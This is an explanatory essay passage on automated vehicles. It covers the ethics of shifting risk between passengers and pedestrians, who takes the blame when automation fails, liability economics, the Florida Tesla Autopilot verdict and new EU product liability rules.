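The strength of the complaint depends partly on whether the people at greater risk also share the benefit. Suppose someone's yearly risk of dying is 100 in a million as a passenger and 20 in a million as a pedestrian. In Koopman's example, the passenger risk falls to zero and the pedestrian risk rises to 60 in a million. That halves this person's total risk but triples the risk for someone who never travels by car.

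Supporters of early release reply that delay also kills people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians hit by drunk drivers. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) calls this perhaps the strongest objection to delaying the technology on ethical grounds. The disagreement is partly about whether putting new people in danger is worse than leaving others in existing danger. Many people think it is, and counting deaths can't settle the question.

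In practice, companies can often avoid choosing between the safety of passengers and pedestrians. A robotaxi that is dangerous to pedestrians can slow down near crossings and schools, which adds a few minutes to its passengers' trips. If a company refuses to do this, it can't fairly claim that the extra pedestrian deaths were necessary to save its passengers. Waymo's figures so far show no shift of harm onto pedestrians, since its cars injure far fewer of them per mile than human drivers do.

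Koopman wants regulators to set a separate minimum for each concern, including overall harm, risk to particular groups and obeying the rules of the road. A car would have to meet all of them but wouldn't have to be perfect on any. However, narrowly missing one minimum could keep a car off the road even if it would save thousands of lives. He leaves some room for such a car by objecting only to a "substantive" increase in risk for a group. Britain's draft principles similarly rule out a "disproportionate" increase. Neither term is precise enough for a regulator to decide what to do about a car that prevents 1,000 deaths among drivers and causes ten more among cyclists.

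### Who gets the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the people working with it can take the blame even though they barely controlled it. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct display of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks instead of shutting down to fix it. They had also told workers to cut corners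 when testing valves.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them alone leaves out the people who designed the control room and decided how to run the plant. A useful test of an operator's blame is whether an ordinary competent person, with the same information and time, would probably have prevented the harm. By this test, the Three Mile Island operators deserve fairly little blame. The Uber operator who was streaming a television show deserves more, although the company had given her a job that people do badly.

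British law tries to prevent this kind of misplaced blame. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence because of how it drives. A company must take general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car needs the person to take over, it must give them enough time, keep driving safely until then, and cope safely if they don't respond.

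The protection ends if the person ignores the request until the time runs out, or if they have tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it shouldn't. If they take over just before a crash that the car has caused, they remain protected unless they then drive worse than a careful and competent driver would in that situation. They also have to prove that the car was driving itself, so they will depend on its records. The protection does not cover someone using partial automation, who remains legally responsible for watching the road.

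### Who pays?

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences. A company that automates a job saves on wages, while the people its machine injures may bear much of the harm. When Uber cut the operators in each test car from two to one, for example, the extra danger fell mainly on other road users.

Liability law can correct this by making the company pay for the harm. Suppose a company could fit a million cars with cameras that check whether drivers are watching the road, at $100 per car, and that this would prevent ten deaths. If the courts value the harm from each death at $20 million, the cameras cost $100 million and prevent $200 million of harm. A company that has to pay for all the harm will fit them. If it expects juries to blame the driver for two-thirds of each crash, it saves only $67 million by fitting them, so it has a financial reason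 to leave them out.

Liability doesn't always fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the accident. After Robert Williams's death, for example, the robot's manufacturer paid, while Ford, which ran the plant, did not have to contribute.

Making companies pay for harm can also discourage them from deploying a machine that saves lives, because they pay for the people the machine kills and nobody pays them for those it saves. This is less of a problem for robotaxis, because human drivers and their insurers already pay for many of the crashes those drivers cause. A company whose cars crash much less often should therefore pay less for crashes than its human competitors. The problem is more serious for a new medical tool if the hospital would have paid nothing for the deaths the tool prevents.

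### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

Tesla's usual defence in such cases was to blame the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. That defence had worked at the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. This trial was the first of its kind in which the victims were bystanders, who had not agreed to use Autopilot and had no chance to read its warnings.

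The jury had to decide whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it in unsafe conditions and it didn't monitor them well enough, and whether Tesla deserved punishment for suggesting that the system was more capable than it was, according to the defence law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, and it also had to pay $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

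With compensation alone, Tesla would have paid for a third of the harm, as in the camera example. With punitive damages, it owes almost twice the total harm. Paying that much can make economic sense if many victims never sue or can't prove their case. If Tesla paid in only about half of the cases where it deserved some of the blame, $243 million each time would cover roughly the total harm from all of them. Nobody knows how often Tesla pays in such cases, and the jury awarded punitive damages to punish its conduct, not to make up for cases where it pays nothing.

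Tesla has appealed, and in November 2026 it again argued that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the verdict could hold back innovation and would require carmakers to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers who represent injured people, which also has money at stake, replies that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products.

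The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce them to about $128 million.

IIHS found no convincing evidence that partial automation adds to the safety benefit of automatic braking, which weakens the innovation argument. Making partial automation more expensive might therefore cause few extra deaths, as long as carmakers kept the automatic braking.

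### New rules in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by its failure to provide a necessary security update.

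The directive also treats shared blame differently from the Florida jury. If a defect and another person's mistake together injure a bystander, the manufacturer owes the bystander full compensation but can try to recover some of it from the other person. On the Florida figures, Tesla would have owed about $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages. Owing full compensation would give manufacturers more reason to prevent crashes that involve careless drivers, especially drivers who cannot pay their share.

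Victims often can't prove a defect because the company holds the data. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. These powers would matter in a case like Cruise's, where the company's first reports were incomplete. The UN rules should also help, since they require driverless cars to record safety data (UN News, 2026).

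The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess a machine before it goes on sale if its safety functions depend on software that learns and can change its own behaviour. A robot that uses such software to detect people and stop would be one example. The assessment can't prevent a factory manager from bypassing an interlock once the machine is installed. That remains a matter for workplace inspectors and the employer's liability.
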